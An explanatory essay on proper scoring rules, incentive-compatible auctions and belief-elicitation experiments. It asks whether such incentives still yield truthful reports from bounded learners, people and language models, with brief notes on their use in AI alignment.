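# Do truth-inducing training incentives still work on learners too limited to represent them?

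## What truth-inducing incentives promise and what they assume about the learner

A truth-inducing incentive is a payment or scoring rule under which a participant does best, on average, by being honest. Economists and statisticians have designed such rules since the middle of the twentieth century for uses such as weather forecasts, auctions and surveys, and AI developers now build some of them into the training of language models. The proofs behind these rules assume an ideal participant who can state the truth, finds the best response to the rule and can do the thinking an honest answer requires. People, bidding programs and neural networks all fall short of this ideal, so even a correct proof does not establish how they will behave.

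### Scoring a forecaster

Weather forecasting supplied one of the earliest of these rules. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system", since they often found it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. His remedy was to have them state probabilities and to score the squared error. The Brier score, in the form used here, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

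Suppose that a weather service pays a forecaster $100 per forecast, minus $100 times the Brier score. The forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and states q. If it rains, the score is (1 − q)²; if it stays dry, the score is q². The forecaster therefore expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief, so the forecast can't change it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21 and a fee of $79. Reporting 100% would change these to 0.30 and $70, and reporting 50% would change them to 0.25 and $75. Small misreports cost the forecaster little, though. Stating 80% instead of 70% lowers the expected fee by $1.

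Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the service penalized the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do best to exaggerate.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the reward that a forecaster with belief Q expects from stating P. A proper rule satisfies S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and a strictly proper one allows equality only when P = Q. They treat scores as rewards, whereas the Brier score is a penalty; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that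 both conventions are in use. Any strictly convex function of the probabilities generates a strictly proper rule, so there are many. One is the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty in training classifiers. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that plain accuracy is not strictly proper. It gives the same score to a program that puts the chance of rain at 51% and one that puts it at 99%, because both predict rain.

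Honesty in this sense means that statements match beliefs, so an honest forecaster can still hold poor beliefs. Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration is also only part of skill. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which distinguished between days, scored 0.19.

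The promise also covers only what a forecaster says in answer to a question, not the decision to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, use the p(1 − p) term to show that someone who wants a low average Brier score should skip questions with uncertain outcomes, even when they know the exact probability. A forecaster who averages 0.16 can expect to worsen that average by forecasting any event whose chance lies between 20% and 80%.

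### Honest bids

Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if honest or intended behaviour gives an ideal agent at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative. The Brier score is one such scheme. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing the concept in 1972 and explains it through a sale that is not incentive compatible. Erika owns a piano and Peter may want it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between the two. Erika gains by naming more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only trades that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a better price in all the others. Peter gains by naming less for the same reason. If each one's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1,000, then even in the best outcome they can sustain with simple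 bidding rules, they trade only when Peter values the piano at least $250 more than Erika does.

A small change to the rules of an auction removes this kind of temptation. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed that the highest sealed bid should win but that the winner should pay the second-highest bid. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* describes this design as replacing guesswork with honesty. For example, a bidder who values a painting at $60 might face one rival. If the rival bids $40, a bid of $60 wins and gains the bidder $20. Any other bid above $40 gains the same amount, because the rival's bid sets the price, while a bid below $40 loses the painting and gains nothing. If the rival bids $75, a bid of $60 loses but costs nothing, and winning would mean paying $75 for something worth $60 to the bidder. Bidding $60 is therefore the best choice,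 because the bidder then wins whenever the price is under $60 and never when it is over.

Truthful bidding is thus a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do, so the bidder needs no opinion about the rival. In an ordinary sealed auction, where winners pay their own bids, the theory provides only an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. With two bidders whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, bidding half one's valuation is such an equilibrium, but it is good advice only if the rival does the same. A dominant strategy requires much less of a participant than an equilibrium does, which is one reason to expect it to still work when participants are not ideal.

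### Told the payoffs, or changed by them

A bidder at an auction hears the rules and decides what to do, but a spam filter is not told the rules. Payoffs affect it only because a training program uses them to alter it.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, the program works out whether raising a given parameter slightly would increase or reduce the penalty, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a learner has only one parameter, the probability of rain that it states every day. The parameter starts at 0.5, and each step is 0.05 times the slope of the Brier score. A rainy day moves it up to 0.55 and a dry day moves it down to 0.45. If it rains on seven days in ten, the parameter rises on average until it reaches about 0.7.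 At that point a rainy day adds 0.03 and a dry day subtracts 0.07, so the changes cancel over ten typical days, and the parameter stays near 0.7, shifting a little with each day's weather. A person scored by the same rule would consult a belief about rain. The learner settles near 0.7 because of how often it rains in its training data, and nothing inside it describes a score, a payment or a reason for honesty.

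Reinforcement learning works with less information. The learner tries an action and receives a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the learner's policy, its rule for choosing outputs or actions, to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the trained agent pursues the reward itself, and the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it generally does not.

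*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training incentives from mechanism design, the branch of economics that builds auctions and similar schemes. Mechanism design takes participants' wants as fixed and arranges real payoffs so that revealing the truth serves those wants. Training shapes the learner's wants, and its designers hope the honesty will carry over to situations without rewards, as when a finished language model answers a user. Sempere and Lawsen draw a similar distinction for forecasting sites, whose human members arrive with their own interests and are not trained from scratch. Both kinds of incentive can apply to a language model, since a developer may train it on a reward and a user may later describe different payoffs in a prompt.

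A learner can therefore "represent" an incentive in two senses. It may have a model of the payoff rule and use it to work out the payoff of each answer, or it may have some parameter setting that produces the behaviour the rule rewards. The one-parameter forecaster has no model of the Brier score but still produces the optimal forecast. Suppose it is given the exact formula and moved to a place where the chance of rain is 90% every day in a wet half-year and 10% every day in a dry one. Forecasting 90% and then 10% would score 0.09 on average. Because the learner can only give one number for the whole year, its best forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25, and having the formula doesn't change this. Lacking a model of the rule may do no harm if the payoffs adjust the learner's parameters directly, but it may do a great deal of harm if the learner has to choose answers by their expected payoffs.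 Neither kind of learner can give the honest answer if no setting of its parameters produces it.

### What the proofs take for granted

Any proof that honest reporting is the best strategy needs a premise about what the participant wants. The Brier calculation above assumes the forecaster cares about average earnings. A risk-averse forecaster might shade a 70% belief towards 50% to narrow the gap between the good payment and the bad one. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes how economists redesigned their scoring rules to account for such people. Besides this premise about preferences, the usual proofs make four assumptions about what the learner can do, and each can fail separately.

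Truth-inducing incentives assume that the learner can express the truth. Gneiting and Raftery give a standard argument that if a model contains the true parameter, fitting the model by maximising a strictly proper score will recover that parameter as data accumulate. A learner has an expressive limit when none of its possible parameter settings or beliefs matches the truth, as with the single number that had to cover two seasons. Restricted model classes in machine learning are the usual example.

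Truth-inducing incentives also assume that the learner will find the best behaviour if it can express it. Under a search limit, the learner can express the optimal behaviour, but its learning process does not reach it. Gradient descent moves in small steps and can stop where no small step brings improvement. A reinforcement learner learns only about the actions it tries. Suppose a bidding program with a valuation of $60 has tried bids of $50 and $60, and its rival bid $20 each time. Both bids earned $40, so the program's experience gives it no reason to prefer the truthful bid, even though it is dominant.

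For a learner that has to choose, the proofs assume that it understands the payoffs, or at least acts in a way that fits them. A bidder who bids truthfully because a friend recommended it satisfies the theory as well as one who has followed the proof. A learner has a comprehension limit when it is told or shown the payoffs but does not work out which behaviour they favour. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson hold that a scheme should therefore have behavioural incentive compatibility as well as the theoretical kind, meaning that real participants, not only ideal ones, should respond to its incentives by being truthful. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), treats this as something to establish by experiment for each mechanism.

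The remaining assumption is that working out an honest answer doesn't take too much computation. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show how this can fail with a bet. A player sees a large odd number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Standard game theory ignores the cost of computing, so its only solution is to work out the answer, however long the number. For a real player, the computing will at some point cost more than the extra dollar, and guessing beats declining only for someone who is right more than 999 times in 1,000. This is a computational limit, meaning that working out the honest answer, or refuting a dishonest one, takes more computation than the learner has. The revelation principle lets economists confine their search for good mechanisms to those in which everyone reports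 truthfully. Halpern and Pass show that it no longer holds in general once computation counts against a player's payoff. Their model still leaves out the effort of discovering which program is best to run.

### Why AI developers care

An AI system may know things that its developers do not, and Friedl and colleagues want to learn those things by asking it. Training on a proper score looks like a natural way to get honest answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for instance, subtracts a scoring rule from the reward of a language model that states its confidence. It proves that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being correct, if and only if the rule is proper. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) treats the supervision of an AI system as a scored report to an overseer who cannot see the system's beliefs,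 and looks for rules that make honesty a dominant strategy whatever those beliefs are. Such a guarantee covers every belief the system might hold, but not cases where training fails to reach the honest report or the system lacks the resources to work out the answer.

Scoring also requires a known outcome, which developers lack for the questions where they most want honest answers. Schemes that pit AI systems against each other or compare their answers are appealing partly for this reason. But these schemes usually promise honesty only in equilibrium, so they depend more on the participants' abilities. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists bounded rationality as an open problem because nobody can tell whether a proposed alignment technique will work without knowing how an AI system's limits affect its behavior. According to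 the institute's research agenda, its alignment team therefore plans to combine theory about the equilibria of training with evidence about what training produces.

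## A scoring rule that people answer less truthfully once they see the payoffs

Economists who paid laboratory participants money according to the Brier score found that reported probabilities bunched towards 50%, and came to blame risk aversion. To correct for it, they used the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, trace the rule to a 1961 paper by Smith and credit Hossain and Okui with popularising it in 2013. It soon became the preferred method in economics experiments. But when Danz and colleagues tested it, participants who saw the payoffs answered less truthfully than those who did not.

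### How the rule works

The participant states a probability q that some event will happen. If it happens, the participant has a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning the prize, say $8. If it does not, the chance is 1 − q². Each chance is one minus the Brier score. Because there is only one prize, participants should want the greatest possible chance of winning it, whether they dislike risk or enjoy it.

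Suppose the event has an 80% chance. Someone who states 80% will have a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, which combine to 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Stating 70% changes the two chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Stating 60% makes them 84% and 64%, or 80% overall. In general, if the true probability is p, the overall chance of winning is one minus the expected Brier score:

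1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

A misreport therefore lowers the chance of winning by (q − p)², the same amount by which it worsens the expected Brier score. Being ten percentage points off lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents when the prize is $8, and being five points off loses 2 cents. The slope of the expected payoff is zero at the truthful report, so very small misreports barely reduce it.

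A different formula would not solve this. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides updated in 2026, shows that no rule paying in chances of a fixed prize has stronger incentives at its weakest point than the binarized quadratic rule. Let G(p) be the best winning chance available to someone with belief p. Under any smooth proper rule, reporting a nearby value q instead of p lowers the chance of winning by about ½G″(p)(q − p)², so a larger G″ means a stronger incentive against small misreports. The slope of G equals the winning chance if the event happens minus the winning chance if it doesn't, so it must stay between −1 and 1. It can rise by at most 2 as p goes from 0 to 1, so G″ averages at most 2. The binarized quadratic rule has G″ = 2 everywhere, so any rule with stronger incentives at some beliefs must have weaker ones at others. A bigger prize raises the expected loss in dollars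 from a misreport but doesn't change the loss in winning chances.

The payoffs also look lopsided. A participant who believes the probability is 80% but states 70% gives up 5 points of winning chance if the event happens and gains 15 if it doesn't. At a true probability of 99%, the temptation is greater. Stating 89% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event doesn't happen, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it does. Both misstatements reduce the overall chance of winning because the event is much more likely to happen than not, but a participant has to weight the two changes by their probabilities to see that. Healy points out that every proper rule has this lopsidedness. Honesty can be optimal only if, for small departures from the truth, the gain in the unlikely case is p/(1 − p) times the loss in the likely one, which is four to one at 80%.

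The proof for the binarized rule thus drops the assumption of risk neutrality, but it assumes that participants combine two chances into one and have no stake in the event. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who, when forecasting an election, may exaggerate their own side's chances even when they are paid for accuracy.

### The urn experiments

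Danz and colleagues wanted a question whose honest answer they already knew. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance that the computer would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and asked them to state that chance. The students then saw one ball from the selected urn, and later a second, and revised their answer each time. They did this for ten rounds, with an $8 prize at stake. Every student read that the most accurate guess would give the largest chance of winning, but students differed in how much else they learned about the payoffs.

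In the Information treatment, students moved a slider and saw the two winning chances for each possible answer. In the calculator treatment, they also had a tool that combined the two chances into one. Students in the No-Information treatment saw no numbers about payoffs. They could ask for the details at the end, and one of the 60 did. Students in the Feedback treatment also started without these numbers, but after each round they saw the chance of winning their answers had earned. A later Description treatment explained the procedure in words only. The calculator treatment had 59 participants and the others had 60 each.

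The table shows the share of false reports, meaning first answers that differed from the stated chance. The last three columns exclude rounds where that chance was 50%.

| Treatment | False, all rounds | False, chance not 50% | Towards 50% | Towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
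| No-Information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

With the payoffs on screen, 85% of students misreported at least once in ten rounds, and their false reports were off by about 17 points on average. Without the payoffs, half of students misreported at least once. Both groups had the same task and slider, so a failure to understand the question cannot explain the difference. The pull towards the centre in the Information treatment is less certain than the rise in false reports, since the gap between 28.3% and 17.2% just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). But the pull disappears when students can't see the payoffs, and a similar pattern appears in the harder questions. When the correct revised answer was well to one side of 50% without being extreme,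 11.6% of answers in the Information treatment were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% without the payoffs.

The Feedback result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that experience corrects mistakes. Students in this treatment began exactly as truthful as the No-Information group, but learning about the incentives from their own results made them less truthful. Within four rounds they were misreporting as often as the Information group, and by the last two rounds their misreporting rate had risen from 21.7% to 34.2%. Misreporting did not rise significantly over the session in any other treatment.

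Danz and colleagues interpret this as the same bias towards the centre, but the direction of the late misreports doesn't fit that well. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of reports moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards 50%. The feedback may be the reason, because it showed only the winning chance for the urn the computer had selected, which was usually the likelier one. A student who said 80% and then saw a 96% chance could easily conclude that 90% would have earned more. That mistake would come from seeing only half the payoffs, not from trying to play safe. Two rounds of data can't settle this, but the treatment is better evidence that payoff information increases misreporting than that it pushes reports to the middle.

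### Two tests, and what fails them

These experiments yield two tests of behavioural incentive compatibility. Telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and when people choose directly among the payoffs, most should pick the theoretically best option. Both are weak requirements, since a rule could meet them even if a large minority misreported.

The binarized rule fails the first in the urn experiments. To test the second, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. In this Incentives-Only treatment, 162 participants chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, with the same winning chances as under the scoring rule. They knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other, but nobody told them which pair was best. When the chance was 20%, half of them chose a pair corresponding to a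 report nearer the centre and a fifth chose one nearer the extreme, so at most 30% can have chosen the best pair. When it was 30%, at most 43% can have done so. Participants had no beliefs to report, so lying can't explain why most of them passed over the pair that the rule was supposed to make most attractive.

The older quadratic rule, which pays the Brier score in money, fails the first test too. In an online version with 60 participants per group, when the chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with payoff information and 25.6% without it. In their 2024 review of such experiments, Danz and colleagues separate indirect tests of behaviour within a mechanism from direct tests of how people respond to the bare incentives. They conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs are not behaviourally incentive compatible, and that the incentives these methods use discourage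 truthful answers.

### Why would payoffs make people less truthful?

Risk aversion, the old explanation, accounts poorly for the misreporting. The binarized rule should reward truthful answers whatever a person's attitude to risk, and the students' measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported.

Some people may fail to combine the two winning chances. The calculator was meant to help them, and it removed the pull to the centre, but many false reports remained. Danz and colleagues use the differences between treatments to roughly divide the false reports in the Information treatment by cause. They attribute 38% to the task itself, since that many occur without any payoff numbers, about 25% to trouble combining the lotteries, and 37% to something else about the incentives. The 25% could easily be too low, because students who scored better on a test of cognitive reflection gained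 more from the calculator, which suggests that others had it but got little out of it.

Hedging is different because people can do it without making a mistake. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. An honest report of 80% gives an 84% chance on average, but only 36% if the blue urn comes up, and some people may dislike that risk. One student wrote that they settled near 50–50 after noticing the guaranteed 75%. If this was a considered preference, the proof fails because it makes a wrong assumption about what people want, and more explanation wouldn't help. If the student believed that 75% was the best chance available, as another participant's comment suggests, the problem is limited comprehension. The experiments don't clearly distinguish these two explanations.

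Because the payoffs are flat, people lose little by following either tendency. This cannot fully explain the untruthful reports, since small penalties alone would let reports stray from the truth in both directions. But it does explain why the rule does so little to stop people who are already inclined to misreport.

### When the bias changes a conclusion

Researchers mostly collect beliefs to explain something else, so Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund. That study found that men enter competitions more often than women who perform equally well, and that men's greater confidence explains part of the gap. In the new version, 142 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents per correct answer, then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer, and then under whichever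 scheme they preferred. Afterwards they stated their chances of having come first, second, third and fourth, answers that were scored with the binarized rule. Only one of the two groups saw the rule's payoff numbers.

Without the payoff numbers, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men with similar performance did. Women were also 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, and this gap shrank to 15 points after accounting for beliefs. That matches the original study. With the numbers, the confidence gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, and the entry gap was 36 points before accounting for beliefs and 38 after. A researcher who had run only this version would have concluded that confidence does not help explain the entry gap.

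Centre bias predicts this pattern because men's beliefs were further from the middle, so a pull towards the middle moves them more and hides the difference between men and women. But the groups were small, and the two estimates of the confidence gap differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so chance could have produced the contrast. Outside evidence makes the No-Information result more believable. Recalde and Vesterlund asked 263 people the original study's simpler question about their rank and found women 25 points less likely than men to say they had come first.

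### Is the effect real, or is it the screen?

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the centre bias. This makes an analytical error unlikely but doesn't show that the effect would appear elsewhere. New data are scarcer. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment for 140 conference participants but got only eight.

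The main challenge to this finding comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They had Ohio State University students answer questions alone and in pairs, and read the pairs' messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Students gave few false answers to the easy questions, even when they could see the payoffs. When asked the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule answered correctly, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payoffs. On a question about a fair coin, 84.8% answered correctly under the binarized rule and 93.7% did without seeing payoffs. Of the 61 pairs using the binarized rule, 8 gave an answer that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat. Errors on harder questions seemed to come from confusion, and according to the University of Queensland's announcement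 of a talk on the experiment, participants often had no precise belief to report.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen led to false answers because its slider made inexact clicking easy, the true probability was in small print, and the payoff numbers were distracting. Inexact clicking can't explain much of the result, because the No-Information students used the same slider, and 40.6% of the Information group's answers (for chances other than 50%) were still false after allowing errors of up to five points. Distraction is harder to rule out. Healy and Kagel ran a further online experiment with about 100 people per treatment, which they call a "robust" rather than an exact replication, and conclude that the results are sensitive to the interface. Healy reports that 86% passed a comprehension test when the binarized payoffs appeared on the decision screen, 95% when they appeared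 only in the instructions, and 98% when there were none.

However, the easy probability questions in the Ohio experiment had answers of 50% and 60%. The Pittsburgh students' pull to the centre was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%, so a question with an answer of 60% leaves little room for it. It seems that payoff information can make answers less truthful, and that the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the information is presented. This is a problem for the method because its proof doesn't account for presentation.

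Healy and Kagel also paid 60 people by a linear rule, under which anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best to state 100%. Almost 90% of individuals and every pair still gave the honest 60% for the jar. The incentives can't explain this honesty, because they rewarded exaggeration. The high rate of honesty under the binarized rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule works.

### Whether to hide the payoffs

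If showing the payoffs makes people less truthful, the obvious response is to leave the numbers out and just tell people that honesty pays best. This worked in Pittsburgh as a way of getting accurate data, and the Description treatment did nearly as well while still telling students the rule. They learned that the computer would draw two random numbers. They would win if the event happened and their report exceeded the smaller number, or if it didn't happen and their report was below the larger one. This is exactly the binarized rule, but hardly anyone will work out the chances of winning from it.

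Hiding the payoffs is less convincing as a way to repair the incentive. Participants who cannot see the payoffs are relying on the experimenter's word, their own honesty, or the lack of any reason to say something else. They would presumably answer the same way if the assurance were false. Danz and colleagues admit that hiding the payoffs is hard to reconcile with the idea of paying people for their choices, and in their own Feedback treatment a few rounds of results undid the benefit. The approach suits a one-off survey much better than a setting in which people see what they earn. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, found that even slightly opaque work contracts can change behaviour a lot, in their case leading workers to put in more effort than was in their interest.

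The assurance also has to be true, and under some payment schemes it can't be. Pęski and Stewart consider a student who earns money for a correct answer and then more for stating accurately how likely that answer is to be right. A student who is unsure which answer is right but certain that one is wrong may do best to choose the wrong one and report near-zero confidence. Pęski and Stewart work out which follow-up questions avoid this problem, so that an experimenter can honestly tell people to do their best on both questions.

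Another option is to stop paying for accuracy. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another incentive compatible method with simply asking, and found that the two paid methods took much more mental effort. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarized rule did poorly even among people who were good with numbers, and simply asking was about as accurate or better. That may not hold when people have a reason to lie.

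Simpler choices are a more promising way to make the incentive effective. In a price list, each row offers $8 if the event happens or $8 with a stated chance, from 1% to 100%, and one randomly chosen row counts. A participant can see, without combining any lotteries, that a false report means getting the worse option in some rows. The payoff is even flatter, though, since a misreport costs half as much as under the binarized rule, and Healy and Kagel found the two methods about equally accurate in practice. Danz and colleagues prefer to ask people for less information. A researcher who only needs to know whether someone thinks an event has more than a 30% chance can ask that, or can pay people for naming the most likely outcome. The answers are less precise, but people can notice the penalty for a false one, and they don't need to have an exact probability in mind.

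## Truthful auctions and school matching played by people and language models

The binarized scoring rule requires people to weight two winning chances by their probabilities, and many don't. A second-price auction doesn't require this, because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. People still make mistakes, mostly by bidding too high. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of the bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 27% equalled it and 6% were below it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and compares human bids with those of language models.

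Overbidding may persist because it usually costs nothing. For the bidder who values a painting at $60, bidding $70 instead changes the outcome only if the rival bids between $60 and $70, in which case the bidder wins the painting but pays more than it is worth to them. Writing down a bid doesn't draw attention to that case. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) set out to explain why people recognize that honest bidding is best in some auctions but not in others with the same dominant strategy.

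### When a dominant strategy is obvious

Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone in it. To verify dominance, one has to compare honesty with each alternative case by case, holding the rivals' behaviour fixed. Write u(S, r) for the payoff from strategy S when the rivals behave in the way r. Then S is dominant if, for every alternative S′,

u(S′, r) ≤ u(S, r) for every r

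Li's stronger condition starts from the first decision at which S and S′ prescribe different moves. S is obviously dominant if, from that decision onwards,

highest u(S′, r) over all r ≤ lowest u(S, r) over all r

The best that can happen after departing from the strategy is no better than the worst that can happen after following it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy and those strategies are honest.

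An ascending clock auction meets this condition. The price starts low and rises, and bidders can drop out at any time but can't return. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. If everyone is honest, the winner and the price are the same as in a second-price auction. For the bidder with a value of $60, honesty means staying in until the price reaches $60 and then quitting.

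Suppose a bidder values the item at $60 and the clock shows $40. Quitting now brings $0. Staying until $60 brings a gain if all the rivals quit earlier and $0 otherwise, so its worst outcome equals the best outcome of quitting. Once the clock reaches $60, quitting still brings $0, while staying can bring either $0, if a rival wins, or a loss. At every price, the worst outcome of bidding honestly is therefore at least as good as the best outcome of deviating.

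A sealed second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof. Suppose a bidder values the item at $60. The bidder makes only one decision, so bids of $60 and $70 diverge at that decision. The worst outcome of bidding $60 is losing and gaining nothing. The best outcome of bidding $70 is beating a rival who bid almost nothing, which gains the bidder nearly $60.

| Decision | Worst outcome of honesty | Best outcome of departing |
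|---|---|---|
| Clock at $40: stay (honest) or quit | $0 | $0 |
| Clock at $60: quit (honest) or stay | $0 | $0 |
| Sealed bid: $60 (honest) or $70 | $0 | almost $60 |

An honest bid would also have beaten that weak rival, but seeing this takes contingent reasoning, which means working through hypothetical cases and comparing the options within each one. Li models an agent who knows every outcome each move might lead to but can't link the outcomes across moves. Such a bidder can't infer that if a $70 bid would win at a price of $30, a $60 bid would too. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that this limited agent can't tell apart from the real one.

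Li's second theorem shows that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can implement exactly those rules that an organiser could carry out while making only promises that each participant can check alone. In a sealed auction, a bidder doesn't see the other bids, so an auctioneer who has read a bid of $60 could invent a rival bid of $59. Anyone who suspects this has good reason to bid less than the painting is worth. In a clock auction, the honest strategy remains best even if some rivals are imaginary.

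Li also found that when the choice is who is in and who is out, as in the sale of one item, obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are essentially all clock auctions, though the price may differ between bidders. Li (2019) later corrected a corner case of that theorem in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

### How people played

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in fixed groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction and half played ten rounds of a clock auction, for prizes worth between $10 and $130. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version of its auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. The instructions did not say which strategy was best, and everyone saw the bids and profits after each round.

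Groups then divided four small cash prizes by serial dictatorship, a procedure in which people choose in order of a random priority score. In the obvious version, they took turns picking a prize. In the other, they all submitted ranked lists at once, and the computer picked for them. Everyone could see what each prize was worth, so the right list ran from the largest sum to the smallest. The list version still fails Li's test, because someone who swaps the two best prizes might get the second-best, while someone who ranks honestly might get the third.

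The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, and how many of the serial dictatorships ended differently than they would have under honest play.

| Game | Rounds | Sealed bid or list | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with X | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
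| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The average error under sealed bids was larger than the profit of about $4 that the winner of a standard auction could expect with honest play. Practice helped in the standard sealed auction but did not close the gap. In the serial dictatorships, 29% of the ranked lists contained a mistake, most often a swap of the two best prizes. Perhaps those students expected the best prize to be gone before their turn, although listing it first would have cost them nothing. Higher stakes did not help. When Li had another 404 students play once for prizes of up to $15, 40% of the groups using lists failed to reach the outcome that honest play would have produced, compared with 8% of those taking turns. Wrong lists cost the students who submitted them $2.30 on average.

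Two mechanisms with the same theoretical guarantee can therefore differ a great deal by the behavioural standard that Danz and colleagues apply to belief elicitation. It is less certain that obviousness is the reason. Li's clock auction differed from the sealed auction in several ways at once, since bidders watched the price rise, acted as it rose and saw how many rivals remained. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, point to a later experiment that separated these features. People bid more truthfully when they saw the clock and when they learned of rivals dropping out, but acting live on the clock made no significant further difference. This fits poorly with the theory, because live bidding is what makes the dominant strategy obvious. A designer who can't run a live auction might therefore get much of the benefit by taking sealed bids and then showing bidders a clock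 that carries out those bids.

### Other kinds of simplicity

Li's definition doesn't depend on how a mechanism describes the choices. As Li points out, every multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, because each question has one right answer whatever anyone else does. Having such a strategy available doesn't help a pupil who can't do the mathematics.

Obvious dominance also ignores how far ahead a player must plan. If White can force a win in chess, a winning strategy is obviously dominant because no other strategy can do better than win, but it is hard to find. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, model players who plan for only some of their own future decisions and revise the plan as new ones come into view. They require the recommended move to be unambiguously better whatever happens beyond this planning horizon.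 In a one-step simple mechanism, a player never has to consider more than one future move at a time. The clock auction qualifies, because a bidder can justify staying at $40 just by planning to quit at the next price. Pycia and Troyan also show that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are equivalent to games in which players repeatedly either pass or claim something and leave, and that only some of these games are simple in practice.

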